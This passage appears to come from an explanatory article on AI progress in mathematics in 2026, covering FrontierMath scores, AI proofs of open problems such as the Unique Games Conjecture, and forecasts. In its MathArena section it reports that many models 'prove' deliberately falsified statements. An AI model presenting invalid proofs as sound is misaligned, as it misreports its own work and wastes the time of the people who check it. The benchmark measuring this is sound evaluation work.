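| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98% | Corrected |

The scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

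Part of the rise comes from the correction. In June 2026 Epoch AI fixed 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another seven. If the faults in all 19 had caused right answers to be marked wrong, no model could have scored above 62% on the original version. Even then, the correction would at most double GPT-5.2 Pro's 31%, leaving it far behind Fable 5.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to many of its problems, but GPT-5.2 Pro's results are evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI's models were trained on them. The model solved 50% of the 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI, compared with 18% of the 28 that OpenAI could see.

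In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that current models could solve less than 70% of the benchmark's problems, however many attempts they got. Models had by then together solved 57% of the problems at least once. About eight months later, Fable 5 solved 87% of Tiers 1 to 3. The estimate may have been right about the models of 2025, but it did not indicate how much the next year's models could solve.

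### Unsolved problems

In January 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt judged that models were working at about the level of contest problems, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*. His assessment was soon out of date, though the first results were modest. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that AI solved a problem that the mathematicians Will Brian and Paul Larson had posed in 2019 and failed to solve. Epoch AI later removed the problem from its list of open problems because it wasn't notable enough.

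On 20 May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős by finding a new arrangement of points. In 1946, Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine calls the result the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and reports that mathematicians substantially improved on it within weeks.

In August OpenAI announced solutions to ten more major problems. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged the company had tried other major problems without success. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results at once, including the Unique Games Conjecture.

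That conjecture concerns a long list of equations of the form

x_i − x_j = b_ij (mod p)

where p is a large prime number and "mod p" means that the numbers wrap around after p, as hours do on a clock. If some choice of values satisfies every equation, it is easy to find one. Pick a value for one unknown, and the equations give the values of the others connected to it. Now suppose that some choice satisfies 99% of the equations, but nobody knows which 99%. The conjecture is that finding values that satisfy even 1% of them is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

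The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, by her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), describes how she and several colleagues spent weeks working out OpenAI's proof with help from GPT-6 Astra. She found the paper impossible to read without AI and its citations often irrelevant. But the proof came with a version in Lean, so a computer had already checked it. Moshkovitz identifies the proof's main innovation as a new kind of code, a way of representing information so that a simple test can detect errors.

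In November Anthropic released a Lean-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, which concerns two similar formulas. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow the same pattern, with some minus signs in the determinant and none in the permanent. Computers can calculate large determinants quickly, but no one had found a fast way to calculate permanents using only addition and multiplication. Anthropic's proof shows that there isn't one. The number of steps for an n × n table grows at least as fast as

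2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

where c is a positive constant and the logarithms are to base 2. The power of n on the right keeps growing with n, so no fixed power, such as n³ or n¹⁰⁰, is ever enough.

Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Bill Gasarch, called this the field's most important result of the year so far. It does not settle whether P equals NP, a more famous question about ordinary computation. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow writes that he doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by people or machines.

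### Choosing what to prove

People chose nearly all of these problems. Mathematicians have to come up with conjectures and judge which ones matter, as well as try to prove them. The Washington Post (2026) quotes Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician, objecting to the idea that they simply pull conjectures from a box and try to prove them. *Beyond Benchmarks* acknowledges that MathArena does not test whether models can propose conjectures.

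Human and AI contributions can be hard to tell apart even when the result is clear. In August 2026 a team solved a long-standing problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃, a well-known object in algebra. One member said that nobody could clearly separate the human and AI contributions, while another credited people with some of the most important decisions. Epoch AI first listed the problem in *FrontierMath* as solved by humans, then in September added a "human + AI" category for cases in which AI was essential but did not work alone.

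Such collaboration is becoming common. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April. Only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution.

### Whether contest scores predict research ability

*Beyond Benchmarks* gives scores for the same models on contests and on research mathematics, so the two can be compared directly. The contest score averages the AIME, HMMT and two sets of harder contest problems. MathArena bases the research questions on results from new papers that have a definite answer. For the last column, it alters a true result to make it false and asks the model to prove it. The model passes if it says that the statement is false or that it can't prove it.

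| Model | Contest answers | USAMO 2026 proofs | Research questions | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% | 59.8% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% | 45.0% | 9.2% |

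The models rank in almost the same order on contest answers as on research questions, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The correlation is 0.86 for proofs and 0.75 for false statements. Seven models are too few for precise estimates, but contest scores clearly give some indication of which model is better at research questions.

Contest scores are much worse at showing how far apart the models are. Step 3.5 Flash, the cheapest model in the table, scored 72% as high as GPT-5.5 on contests, but only 45% as high on proofs and 13% as high on false statements. This fits the results from 2025, when small models nearly matched GPT-5 on the AIME but fell behind on harder contests.

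The last column matters because a researcher doesn't know in advance whether a conjecture is true. A model that "proves" whatever it is given wastes the time of anyone who checks its work. Lean removes most of this problem by rejecting invalid proofs, but writing proofs in Lean is a separate skill. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 wrote valid Lean proofs for only 17% of the research statements in MathArena's test.

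A high score on problems with known answers also does little to predict whether a model will solve a given open problem. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 important unsolved problems. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300, and had to write the proof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, in the same month that OpenAI announced its 98% score on FrontierMath Tier 4. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which had scored about 88% and 75% on Tier 4, solved none.

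Astra's score fell from 98% on solved problems to 3% on unsolved ones. Solving 3% is not a poor result, because mathematicians have failed to solve these problems for decades and the requirement to write proofs in Lean makes the task harder. The proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on.

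Epoch AI made further attempts with bigger budgets and different set-ups, but these helped only a little, bringing the total to five problems solved at a cost of more than $220,000. Astra solved two of the five every time it tried them, but never solved most of the others in two to five attempts, so its success seems to depend more on the problem than on luck.

OpenAI's October release came from a newer model, which solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. This is hard to compare with the 3% in Epoch AI's test. That test had only 68 problems, so the margin of error around its result extends up to about 10%. OpenAI also used a different list of problems and did not provide a Lean proof for every result. OpenAI retracted a claim of partial progress on the Hodge conjecture because of a sign error.

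The amount of computing used varies even more for research results than for exams. Aaronson reports that the October model used about three hours of computing per solved problem, at the level of OpenAI's Pro models. A month earlier, OpenAI used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on its result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Neither is comparable with one attempt at an AIME paper, so a contest score doesn't measure what a company could achieve by spending more.

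### Cotra's prediction about a research paper

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra estimated that by the end of the year AI had about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and about a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish.

AI met the first target in July. Cotra scored her predictions in August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026). She had expected to count the second target as met too, because AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs. Several people objected that the agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper themselves. Cotra called the result ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", because she had mainly been thinking about the mathematics.

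Her judgement and the objection both look right. The Unique Games proof would be important enough for any journal, but Moshkovitz's struggle to read it suggests that a referee might send the paper back. A question about whether AI can prove a publishable theorem would have resolved as yes by August. The words "write a paper" added a requirement to write clearly, which contest graders test only in part.

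Cotra also points out that she chose milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI too. Contest problems and famous conjectures are also easy to specify. Her harder prediction about organising a 100-guest wedding was far from coming true.

### What AMC scores could tell a forecaster in 2023

The time between milestones became shorter:

| Date | Milestone | Months since the previous one |
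|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 gets ten of 25 questions right on the AMC 12 | – |
| September 2024 | o1 averages 74% on the AIME | 18 |
| July 2025 | Two systems reach olympiad gold | 10 |
| May 2026 | An OpenAI model disproves Erdős's unit distance conjecture | 10 |
| October 2026 | An OpenAI model proves the Unique Games Conjecture | 5 |

Someone forecasting in March 2023 could have extrapolated from the AMC 12, on which GPT-3.5 got 30 points and GPT-4 got 60. At 30 points per generation and one generation a year, a model would reach the maximum of 150 in spring 2026, which was when AI disproved Erdős's conjecture. Extrapolating from the AMC 10 would have predicted a decline, because GPT-4 scored lower on it than GPT-3.5.

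Human experience would have been an even worse guide to the timing. A talented student might take ten years to get from the AMC to a first research paper, and few ever prove a famous conjecture. Human experience was more useful for predicting the order of the stages. Models did well on the AIME before they could write olympiad proofs, and reached olympiad gold before they solved historically important problems. But the stages overlapped. The Erdős result came two months before any AI got full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad, although a model might have been capable of full marks earlier, because the olympiad takes place only once a year.

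The intervals may not keep shrinking, but experts have also misjudged what comes next. In October 2026 OpenAI found a way to multiply two n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps. Gasarch thought this might be the best possible, but wrote on Computational Complexity that it had never occurred to him that anyone would prove it. About a month later OpenAI proved it for methods that use only the four arithmetic operations.
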